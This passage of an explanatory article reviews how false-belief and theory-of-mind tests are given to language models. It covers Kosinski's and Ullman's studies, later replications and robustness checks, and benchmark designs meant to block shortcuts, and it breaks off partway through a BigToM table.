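# Whether language models track other agents' beliefs: how it is tested and whether the results can be reproduced

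## What does a false-belief test ask, and what is a pass taken to show?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to others and to use those states in reasoning. Part of it is belief tracking, which means keeping a record of what each person believes, separate from what is true. Psychologists usually test this with a false-belief task, which they devised for young children in the early 1980s. The task is a short story in which something changes without a character's knowledge, followed by a question about what the character believes or will do. Researchers now give written versions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), most work on theory of mind in machines has used false-belief tests, usually a story about a moved object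 or a misleading container.

### Two stories and their controls

Wimmer and Perner published the moved-object story in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it somewhere else. Children who hear the story are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, although they know the chocolate is no longer there.

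Each child in the study saw two such sketches. According to the abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds, 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds pointed to the right place both times. Poor memory explains little of this, because the 4- to 6-year-olds had forgotten the starting place in only about a fifth of the cases where they went wrong. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found a similar rise, from below chance to above it over the preschool years, across countries and many variants of the task. The youngest children score below chance because, rather than guessing, they typically say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is.

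Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified the story in 1985 for use with autistic children. In their version, Sally leaves an object in her basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out. Sally's belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could predict where she will look from where the object is, without thinking about her mind. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces this argument to Dennett and other commentators on chimpanzee research.

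A child could pass a false-belief test by assuming that anyone who leaves the room gets things wrong. The true-belief control checks for this with a matched story in which the character learns of the change, so the correct answer is the current state of the world. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses such pairs to test both people and language models. In one false-belief passage, Sean puts a book in a box and goes to the kitchen, and Anna moves the book to a basket while he is out. In the control, Sean watches Anna move it before he goes to the kitchen. He leaves the room in both stories, but he should think the book is in the box in the first and in the basket in the second.

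These controls have also complicated the research on children. As Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) recount in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, three-year-olds pass them, but children from about 4 to 7, who do well on false beliefs, often fail them. One explanation is that these older children use a rule of thumb that people who saw everything act successfully and people who missed something act wrongly. The other is that the control question is so trivial that children suspect a trick. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür favour the second explanation because, under some conditions, children passed both kinds of story once the experimenter had warned them that some questions were meant for much younger children. A version of the test by Fabricius, with a third box that never holds the chocolate, is evidence against this explanation. Young children split evenly between the two empty boxes, as the rule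 of thumb predicts (Medical Xpress, 2021). Maxi's belief is false in this version, so a trivial question can hardly be the cause. The dispute was still going in 2026, when *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* appeared as a reply to Fabricius.

The mislabelled-container story goes back to *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987), and its classic version uses a Smarties tube with a pencil inside. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and reads the label without looking inside. She then phones a friend to say what she has found a bag full of, and the model completes the sentence. Kosinski wrote three true-belief controls for each story. He ran this story and its controls on a June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4,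 generating 1,000 completions for each prompt.

| Version of the story | What Sam should say | Completions with that word |
|---|---|---|
| Sam reads the wrong label, bag closed | chocolate | 100% |
| Sam looks inside first | popcorn | 88.5% |
| The label is correct | popcorn | 99.7% |
| A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and she believes it | popcorn | 99.6% |

Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate to make eight stories, and for each he checked whether the model could identify the bag's real contents. A model had to get all 16 answers right to pass a task, so it could not pass by always favoring "chocolate" or whatever the label said.

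All these questions concern first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Suppose Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the chocolate, and Anne does not notice her. Sally now knows where the chocolate is, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is still in the basket. To say where Anne expects Sally to look, a reader has to distinguish what Anne thinks Sally believes from what Sally actually believes, and both from where the chocolate is.

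### Putting the story to a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments (one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"). The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "bat" reflect its sporting sense if "baseball" appeared before it. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The numbers computed between input and output are the model's internal activity, which later experiments on belief tracking read or alter.

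A base model has had only this training in prediction. Developers train an instruction-tuned model further to follow requests, often using human ratings of its replies. A reasoning model has had additional training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or inspect that exact version, whereas a closed model stays on its provider's computers and the provider can change or withdraw it.

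Researchers put the false-belief question in one of two ways. They can end the story with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the", and compare the probabilities of the two possible endings. Trott, Jones and colleagues used the log odds:

log odds = log p(box) − log p(basket)

If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log odds are about 1.1. A positive value is correct if Sean missed the move and wrong if he saw it. Trott and colleagues wrote 12 stories in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. They mentioned each location twice and varied which came first and which came last, so that a model could not get the answer from word order or word counts. Half the passages state the belief directly ("thinks") and half imply it through an action ("goes to get the book from").

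A model is sensitive to what Sean knows if its log odds fall when he sees the move. But if they fell only from 1.1 to 0.3, the model would still favour the box in both stories, so sensitivity is a weaker finding than accuracy. Accuracy must also be measured on the controls, and Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, argue for judging models on true and false beliefs together. Otherwise, a model that always answered as if Sean had missed the move would get a perfect score.

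The alternative is to ask the model a question and read its reply, as one would with a person. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) used replies to compare two families of models with 1,907 people on a range of theory-of-mind tests. Replies suit instruction-tuned and reasoning models, which have been trained to answer questions. A probability taken straight after the story gives a reasoning model no room for its intermediate steps. But replies vary in form, and someone has to grade them. Kosinski avoided open questions for that reason and wrote sentence openings whose next word would show the model's answer. Comparing two fixed endings, however, can credit a model whose most likely next word was neither of them. The same model may well score differently under the two methods, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one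 was used.

### What a pass might support

If a model passes the test and its controls, the most modest claim is that it answers stories of this kind correctly. A stronger claim is that it represents the character's belief, meaning that its internal activity encodes where Sally thinks the chocolate is separately from where it actually is, and that its answer depends on this representation. A still stronger claim is that the model has theory of mind, which also covers desires, intentions and much else, in situations quite unlike the story.

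Correct answers establish only the modest claim. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) lists three ways a model might arrive at correct answers: circuitry specialised for other minds, memory of common false-belief stories and their answers, or general computations that work just as well on problems that don't involve minds. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which of these produced them.

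Bloom and German had pressed a related point about children, well before anyone tested a chatbot. In their view the task demands more than theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look and not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a version with no beliefs in it, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. They even fail a task in which they must merely report where a marble is behind a screen after watching a replica marble move in front of it. So a 3-year-old's failure on Sally and Anne need not come from any difficulty with beliefs. (Older autistic children pass the photograph and screen tasks and still fail the belief task, which does suggest a specific difficulty with beliefs.)

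The task also tests only part of theory of mind, since understanding other people involves much more than understanding false beliefs. Two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf name it and point to it more often if their parent was absent when it was put there. Children of that age can also pretend and can understand what other people are trying to do. Wellman and colleagues dispute part of this argument. They found that the age trend remains in easier versions of the task, and they conclude that children's understanding of belief really does change in these years.

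That dispute is about what failing the test shows. Bloom and German do treat passing as significant, writing that a 2-year-old or a chimpanzee that passed "would be big news". It is doubtful that a language model's pass should carry the same weight, because a model, unlike a chimpanzee, may have read many false-belief stories, perhaps including the test items themselves, a problem known as contamination.

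Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish two questions. A person who observes an action A uses some computation f to attribute a mental state M to whoever performed it. A model given the same action uses f′ to produce M′. The first question is whether M = M′, meaning that the model's answers match human answers. The second is whether f = f′, meaning that the model reaches its answers by the same computation. A lookup table of products matches human answers in multiplication without multiplying anything. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about language models comes from mixing up these questions, with favourable studies mostly showing matching answers and unfavourable ones mostly disputing that the computation is the same. They also reject the dilemma that Kosinski's results seemed to pose, that either models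 have theory of mind or the tests never measured it in people. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot would pass the mirror test of self-recognition, but we could not infer from this how people pass it.

Hu and colleagues want research to focus on the computation, but psychologists do not agree on what f, the human computation, is. Some think that people reason backwards from a theory of how minds produce actions, others that people simulate the decision themselves, and others that they infer mental states more directly from visible features. A strict test of f = f′ therefore has no agreed account of f to compare a model with. The claim that a model represents beliefs is weaker, because a model could keep a separate record of what Sally believes, and use it, in a way that no human brain does.

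Even when it is clear what a test should measure, a model can pass without tracking beliefs or fail for unrelated reasons. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, "kitchen" is the correct answer about Anne's belief, but a model could also give that answer because forks are usually in kitchens. The provider of a closed model may also train it on the items it failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away" the test. A model can fail because an item has become long or odd, or because it requires physical knowledge that has little to do with minds. Hu and colleagues recommend using openly accessible models, controlling for these extra demands, and measuring how people score instead of assuming they get 100%.

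### Rerun, replication and robustness test

Researchers who check a published result may be doing any of three quite different things, and a failure means something different in each case.

A rerun repeats a study with the same materials, code and model version. If the results differ, the likely causes are an error, an unreported setting or randomness in the model; Kosinski saw slight variation even at the setting meant to minimise it. The 2022 study by Trott, Jones and colleagues can no longer be rerun. Its 192 passages and code are public, but text-davinci-002, the closed GPT-3 model it used, is no longer available.

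A replication repeats an experiment with new models, new data or a new team to see whether the finding holds. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 41 open-weight models. Of these, 14 were sensitive to what the character knew, as GPT-3 had been. The other 27 show that the finding does not hold for language models in general, though they do not show that the GPT-3 result was a mistake.

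A robustness test changes the items in ways that should not matter to a competent reader, to see whether models still perform well. In the best-known example, from Ullman (2023), the popcorn bag is now transparent, so Sam can see what is in it regardless of the label. The correct answer changes, but the story should be no harder for a reader who is following what Sam can see. Models that had passed the original still answered "chocolate". This kind of failure bears most directly on belief tracking because it suggests that the earlier passes came from a shortcut. It isn't conclusive, because Strachan and colleagues found that people also do worse on such altered stories, though not nearly as badly as the models did.

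## Do language models pass, and do small changes to the story make them fail?

In February 2023 Kosinski posted a preprint titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He argued that a language model can develop theory of mind without anyone building it in. Human writing is full of people with knowledge, desires and mistaken beliefs, so a network trained to predict it would do better if it could work out what the characters believe. Some researchers found similar abilities in their own tests, while others found that the abilities disappeared when they changed a detail of the story. Kosinski revised the study several times in response, and PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published it in late 2024.

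### Forty tasks and an all-or-nothing score

Kosinski gave 11 models 20 mislabelled-container tasks and 20 moved-object tasks. The models ranged from GPT-1, released in 2018, to the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4. The classic stories were very likely in their training data, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones. Each task had eight scenarios, including controls and reversed versions, and each scenario had two unfinished sentences. To pass a task, a model had to complete all 16 sentences correctly.

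The smaller and older models solved none of the tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, solved 20%, as did the slightly older GPT-3-davinci-003. ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, doing better on mislabelled containers (90%) than on moved objects (60%).

The scoring rule makes the models look further apart than their individual answers may have been. Suppose a model completes each sentence correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent. Then

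probability of solving a task = p¹⁶

A task counts as solved only if the model gets all 16 of its sentences right. If errors were independent, a model that got 95% of sentences right would solve only 44% of the tasks, and the rise from 20% to 75% of tasks solved could reflect an improvement from about 90% to 98% on single sentences. Errors are probably not independent, since a story that confuses a model in one version is likely to confuse it in another. Even without that assumption, a model can fail most tasks while getting most sentences right. GPT-3.5-turbo failed 32 of the 40 tasks, and if it made one mistake in each, it still got 95% of the 640 sentences right. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, because a model that guessed between two words would solve only one task in 65,536.

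The same arithmetic could explain why GPT-3-davinci-003's score fell when Kosinski added the true-belief controls. The model solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the study, 60% after he revised the stories on his reviewers' advice, and 20% once the controls counted too. Kosinski connects the last drop with superficial language patterns, which can produce the right answer to a false-belief story but would mislead a model on the controls. But a task has 16 sentences to complete with the controls and only four without them. If errors are independent, a model that solves 60% of the short tasks would solve 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the long ones, even if the controls were no harder than the rest. The drop to 20% is therefore not evidence that the controls exposed a shortcut. The controls do show that ChatGPT-4 was not simply answering as if every character had a false belief.

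Kosinski also gave ChatGPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. The model predicted throughout that the bag contained popcorn. Its prediction of what Sam would tell her friend began to shift towards chocolate when the story mentioned the wrong label, and settled there once it was clear that Sam had not looked inside. A model that tracked Sam's belief would be expected to behave this way, but a model that had learned how such stories usually go might do the same.

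Kosinski describes ChatGPT-4's score as on a par with that of six-year-olds. The comparison is loose because the children's figure is an average from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, and no child took these 40 tasks. He also notes that studies of children usually use less strict scoring.

### Eight alterations

Ullman (2023) replied within weeks of the first preprint with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He altered each of Kosinski's two example stories in four ways and tested the version of GPT-3.5 that had performed best in Kosinski's tests.

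Given the original popcorn story and the opening "She believes that the bag is full of", the model correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Ullman's first alteration makes the bag transparent. Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn and has no reason to believe the label over what she sees. The model still gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

Ullman also told the model that Sam was delighted to have found the bag and had it complete the sentence "She loves eating". The model favoured popcorn, the right answer, over chocolate by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of his paper had reported a failure on this question too. He traced the mistake to an accidental double space before one sentence of the story, which made the model favour chocolate by 53% to 39%. An extra space doesn't change what Sam can see, so at least on this question, the model's answer depended on something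 other than her belief.

| Alteration | Expected answer | Probability the model gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | anything but chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label, and she believes the friend | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |
| John's cat moves between transparent containers | the new one | 94% |
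| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | the new one | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | the new one | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | the new one | 99% |

Some of these items have clearer answers than others. Sam would presumably not believe a label she had invented. But the cat stories keep a sentence from the original about John not knowing what happened while he was away, and the version about Mark applies it to him too. Mark moved the cat himself, so a reader could reasonably hesitate over the answer.

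Ullman thinks eight failures should outweigh a much longer list of successes. If a machine gets a hundred small products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody would say it has learned 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests it never had the general method. Kosinski replies that Ullman picked two tasks out of 40, and that a few examples cannot show how often a model fails. He adds that the model might have failed only because it doesn't understand transparency, much as a child might fail an intelligence test for not knowing what a regatta is.

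In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira and colleagues systematically applied alterations like Ullman's to Kosinski's stories and found that failures were common. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of the transparent-container items correctly, although models from the same family had done well on the original containers.

Ullman did not supply a program for generating altered stories because he worried that developers would train models on its output, and passing would then be even weaker evidence that a model tracks beliefs. However, benchmarks such as ExploreToM and StorySim have since generated stories automatically.

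### Accept the tests or reject them?

In his first preprint, Kosinski presented a choice between crediting the models with theory of mind and giving up the tests. According to Ullman, Kosinski chose to credit the models.

Kosinski's later versions are more guarded. The PNAS abstract refers to a "ToM-like ability" that may have emerged in models. In the February 2024 preprint, he uses a thought experiment in which each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain is replaced by a small room, where an operator follows written instructions for passing on signals. No operator understands Chinese, but Kosinski thinks the whole system would, and that it would also have theory of mind. If so, theory of mind must appear somewhere between one neuron and a complete brain. He leaves it to the reader to decide whether current models have reached that point.

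Ullman rejects the dilemma for two reasons. First, the models he tested did not pass. Second, people judge minds by how behaviour comes about as well as by the behaviour itself, which would still matter if the models had passed. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not a recording triggered by a motion detector. Children receive far less language than a model does, and there is reason to think they are built differently, so a test can be informative about children without being informative about machines. Ullman later developed this position with Hu and other colleagues.

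I think the second reason is sound but incomplete. Someone defending Kosinski could object that it lets a sceptic dismiss any score. It works only if the sceptic also explains which internal processes would count as theory of mind.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a PNAS letter about Kosinski's article, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compare the problem with research on animals, where investigators try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting an animal with theory of mind. The sudden jump in performance makes them suspect that developers trained or engineered the newer models to solve these tasks. This is weak evidence, because all-or-nothing scoring can turn a modest improvement into a jump. But they also propose testing whether a model attributes false beliefs wherever the familiar pattern appears, even if the container is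 transparent, as they would expect from a model trained on false-belief stories. They would also like to see tasks with an entirely new structure, because replacing the names and objects leaves the pattern intact.

Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply, but his article contains a partial one. He writes that exposure to stories about mistaken people is part of his hypothesis, and that children also seem to acquire theory of mind through exposure. He also argues that a model that had memorised the answers to similar tasks would still have to adapt them to the controls and the reversed versions. Neither argument addresses the transparent container, a task that Shapira and colleagues had already found GPT-4 usually failed. By the letter's criterion, these failures point to explicit training, but that inference depends on why the model failed.

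### Why the transparent container causes trouble

To answer "popcorn", a reader has to infer that a transparent bag lets people see what is in it, that someone who reads the label is looking at the bag, and that someone who looks at popcorn through clear plastic recognises it as popcorn. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tried to find which inference models failed to make. Their method, SCALPEL, is to add a few words that state one of these inferences and see whether the score recovers.

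Pi and colleagues started from test items by Shapira and colleagues. In one example, Anna can see the ice cream in a container labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model must complete "She loves eating" with one of the two foods. The right answer is ice cream, because Anna can see it. Pi and colleagues used 14 such scenarios, swapped contents and labels to balance out any associations, and collected 20 answers per item from each of two 2023 models. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

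| What the altered story adds | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" instead | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
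| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. These results don't support Kosinski's suggestion about transparency, although Pi and colleagues note that the models might still have misunderstood the word. Mentioning that Anna looks at the container helped, but both models remained below chance. Performance improved much more when the story stated that she recognises the contents.

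That sentence might have worked for some other reason. It puts more words between the label and the answer, and it mentions Anna's mind. The last two rows test these explanations. A sentence of the same length about recognising the label raised GPT-4's score only slightly, and one about visualising the contents raised it to 56%. Each explanation accounts for part of the gain, then, and neither for most of it. (By the time Pi and colleagues ran these two versions, OpenAI had retired their GPT-3.5 model.)

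They conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface patterns, because the repaired stories are no closer to Kosinski's originals than the stories it failed. This also weakens the test in the PNAS letter. A model that had only learned to answer with the label should have kept doing so, but GPT-4 stopped when one clause was added.

It is less clear that the result shows GPT-4 has a theory of mind, because the clause that led it to the right answer nearly states what Anna believes. Inferring what someone believes from what she sees is a large part of belief tracking, and GPT-4 did not do this without help. Pi and colleagues accept this point, describing the missing inferences as arguably crucial to theory of mind and judging the models less robust than people.

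### People find some of the alterations hard too

Ullman assumed that his changes to the stories would not matter to anyone with theory of mind, and for a year nobody published a check of that assumption. The first was *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, by Strachan and colleagues. Both the people and the models in the study were almost perfect on ordinary moved-object stories, including newly written ones. Strachan and colleagues then tested altered stories, after a reviewer asked for harder tests.

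According to their reply, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, they adapted Ullman's four changes to the cat story to three different stories, which gave 15 items, and asked about 50 people to answer each item. The GPT models again did poorly, but people also failed half the items. People did well if the character's belief had changed before he came back into the room, as when Mark phones John, or when the question is about Mark himself. They did badly if the character could learn of the move only on his return, by seeing the object through glass or on top of something.

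I suspect many readers imagine John walking in and heading straight for the basket, which the story doesn't rule out. The question "where will he look?" can refer to the moment before he has looked around or the moment after. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people had followed the familiar script or had overlooked how transparent objects work. In either case, a model that gives the unexpected answer to these items may be answering as a person would.

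The finding does not cover the transparent-bag story, although Pi and colleagues cite it as if it did. The altered items that Strachan and colleagues describe are all moved-object stories. The bag story is also harder to read a second way, since Sam is already looking at the bag.

The reviewer who asked for harder tests gave an example. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, with concert tickets in the side pocket. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out but waits until Anna is back and then moves them to the front pocket. When asked where Anna will look for the tickets at the venue, GPT-4 wrongly chose the side pocket. The reviewer guessed that developmental psychologists, having read many Sally–Anne stories, might skim this one and make the same mistake.

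The rest of the study shows that a small change in wording can also make a model pass. GPT-4 scored above people on irony, hints and stories about misleading remarks, but below them on faux pas, where a character offends someone without knowing it. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains and Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or did not know, it was right every time. LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model, scored above people on the original question, where the right answer is always that the speaker did not know. It gave the same answer in new versions where the speaker evidently did know, so its high score probably came from a bias towards assuming ignorance.

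### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

All the questions so far have been about what one character believes. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested longer chains of mental states, such as "Ann thinks that Bob wants Carol to believe...". They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements, half about mental states and half about facts. The chains run from order 2 to order 6. This count includes the reader's own state of mind, so an ordinary Sally–Anne question would be order 2.

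More than 29,000 people in the UK each read one story and judged whether one statement was true or false. Street and colleagues tested five models by comparing the total probability each assigned to "true" with the total it assigned to "false". People got 90% of the mental-state statements right, GPT-4 got 89%, and Google's Flan-PaLM got 84%. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. It answered "true" to 44% of all statements when the question offered "true or false", and to 23% when it offered "false or true". The order had no effect on GPT-4.

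Street and colleagues took a majority vote on each statement, so the human score of 90% is the share of statements on which most people were right. The "adult human performance" in the title therefore refers to a group's majority answers, and a typical person could well score lower.

GPT-4's lead over people at order 6, which the abstract also reports, is not statistically significant. GPT-4 gave 52 correct answers out of 56 (93%) and people gave 46 (82%), on 14 statements each asked under four conditions. At order 5, people did significantly better than GPT-4, by 98% to 82%. Both did better on factual statements of matching length than on statements about mental states, which suggests that keeping track of a long sentence was not the only difficulty.

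The journal published the study in January 2026, but Street and colleagues collected the models' answers in 2023 and January 2024. The results are evidence about the same generation of models as those tested by Kosinski and by Pi and colleagues, not about the state of the art.

### Reasoning models

None of these studies included a reasoning model. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) tested four: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. Claude's reasoning can be switched off, so the study tested it with and without reasoning. The tasks came from *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), which compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10 and found that most of the models did worse than the children on some tasks. The four newer models answered nearly everything correctly. The only error on first-order and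 second-order Sally–Anne stories came from Grok-3-mini, which attributed one character's knowledge to another.

To test the alterations, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories, because models could have been trained on Ullman's. In one, Jake, who loves shoes, finds a see-through cardboard box that holds toys but is labeled as Nike shoes. They asked two questions about each story. They gave full marks when both the answer and the reasoning were right, and half marks when the answer was close or the model corrected itself when questioned. The table shows the average score for each pair of questions, out of 1.

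| Alteration | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent container | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Character cannot read | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Friend says to ignore the label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Character wrote the label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
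| Object moved from on top of one thing to another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character hears of the move by phone | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These models had little trouble with the transparent-container story, which GPT-4 had failed four times out of five. Excluding the two rows of near-zero scores, Claude averaged 1.00 with reasoning and 0.70 without. However, there is only one story per alteration. The models also date from 2025, so the scores don't describe those in use at the end of 2026.

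De Haan and colleagues believe that the two hard alterations require a reader to picture the scene, which is easy for people but not for models. But people also failed these two kinds of change in the study by Strachan and colleagues, and both people and models handled the phone call well. The new wording makes the expected answer even more doubtful. In Ullman's story about the cat on the basket, John looks around the room. In the new story, Adu only enters the room, and the model has to say where he will look for his flower. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look where he had left it. Perhaps Claude recognised the type of story and stopped reading closely. Many adults might give the same answer, and since nobody has reported giving these stories to people, the scores of zero are weak evidence that models fail to track beliefs.

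De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the models more reliable at reaching answers already within their ability, but did not give them a new way of thinking about minds. They rely partly on Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning training mostly helps a model find solutions that its base model could also reach. They also describe how Claude, with reasoning off, said that Jake would believe a false label he had written himself. When asked "Why?", Claude reversed its answer and correctly explained the mistake.

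In that example, Claude may instead have taken the question as a hint that it was wrong, since its second reply began by telling the questioner that he was right to object. A better test would be to ask a base model the same question many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer unprompted. De Haan and colleagues recommend this for future work and acknowledge that Claude with its reasoning switched off is not a base model.

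They also reproduce benchmark results from Kim and colleagues (2025) that are harder to reconcile with a general gain in robustness. One benchmark consists of reworded Sally–Anne stories with true-belief controls. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions right. The reasoning model o1-preview got 100% and 36%. Its average is higher, but it too often treated characters as mistaken when they were not, which is the error the controls are meant to detect. When o3-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% and its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. The later o1 model's true-belief score instead rose from 37% to 49%, while its false-belief score barely changed.

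## How are benchmarks built so that shortcuts do not work?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key. Kosinski relied on an assistant to write his 40 tasks by hand, while a program can generate thousands of stories in an afternoon. But a program also repeats the same patterns across those stories, and a model can score well by learning a pattern. A shortcut is any way to reach the right answer without tracking beliefs. False-belief stories can allow at least five shortcuts.

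| Shortcut | Why it can work | Design that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the first place mentioned | The character usually saw the object there | True-belief controls, and varying the order in which the places appear |
| Name the last place mentioned | The object is usually there now, which is the true-belief answer | As many false-belief stories as controls |
| Repeat the only value mentioned | The text contains just one possible answer | Mentioning both values, or making the only one wrong |
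| Recognise the plot | Someone leaving the room signals a false belief | Controls with the same signal, and new sequences of events |
| Choose what is likely anyway | Forks are usually in kitchens | Swapping the two places, or pairing objects and places at random |

Controls rule out a shortcut only if they contain the signal a model might be using. Suppose every story names the object's first location and then its second. The first set below has only false-belief stories. In the second set, half the stories are controls in which the character stays in the room and watches the move. In the third set, the characters in the controls watch the move and then leave, as Sean does in one of the stories by Trott and colleagues.

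| Rule | False-belief stories only | Controls: character stays | Controls: character leaves after the move | Third set, both stories of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first location | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always name the last location | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| First location if the character ever leaves, otherwise the last | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
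| Track the belief | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule about leaving gets a perfect score on the second set, even though that set is balanced. The rule fails only when an agent also leaves in the controls. Scoring in pairs is even stricter, because a fixed rule then scores lower than random guessing.

### ToMi: equal numbers of each story

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early set of generated stories modelled on tests for children. The neural networks of the time failed on them, and did even worse when the test stories contained random extra sentences. The stories in this set were so formulaic that a model trained on them could learn the formula. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced ToMi to fix this. Its program records every character's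 beliefs as it writes a story, and discards stories until it has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories. It also adds irrelevant sentences and varies the order of events.

In one ToMi story, Carter and Abigail enter the porch, and the potato is in the green suitcase. After Abigail goes to the hall, Carter moves the potato to the green envelope. We also learn that someone called Oliver dislikes the kitchen. Abigail will look for the potato in the suitcase. Later studies usually score ToMi by the share of questions a model gets right.

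Discarding stories matters because most random stories don't test beliefs. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, generated random stories from ToMi's three kinds of action (entering a room, leaving it and moving an object). In at least 78% of them, the answers to questions about beliefs never depended on which character the question was about. A model could answer every question about those stories by tracking where the object was moved.

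ToMi's random pairings also prevent a model from relying on knowledge of where things usually are, since potatoes are no more likely to be in suitcases than in envelopes. However, they make the stories strange and sometimes unclear. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, object that ToMi demands a lot of memory and does not make clear who can see what. For example, the potato story never mentions that the suitcase is in the porch, so the reader has to assume that Abigail saw the potato there.

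### BigToM: changing one cause at a time

Gandhi and colleagues built the BigToM benchmark from a causal template, which is a story plan with separate slots for what a character sees, believes, wants and does. This lets one element change while the rest stay the same. They asked GPT-4 to write one sentence for each slot. For a pearl diver called Mei, it filled the slots roughly as follows.

| Slot | Content |
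|---|---|
| Context | Mei dives for pearls near a village in Japan |
| Desire | She wants a perfect pearl for her grandmother |
| First percept | She spots an oyster of the right size and age |
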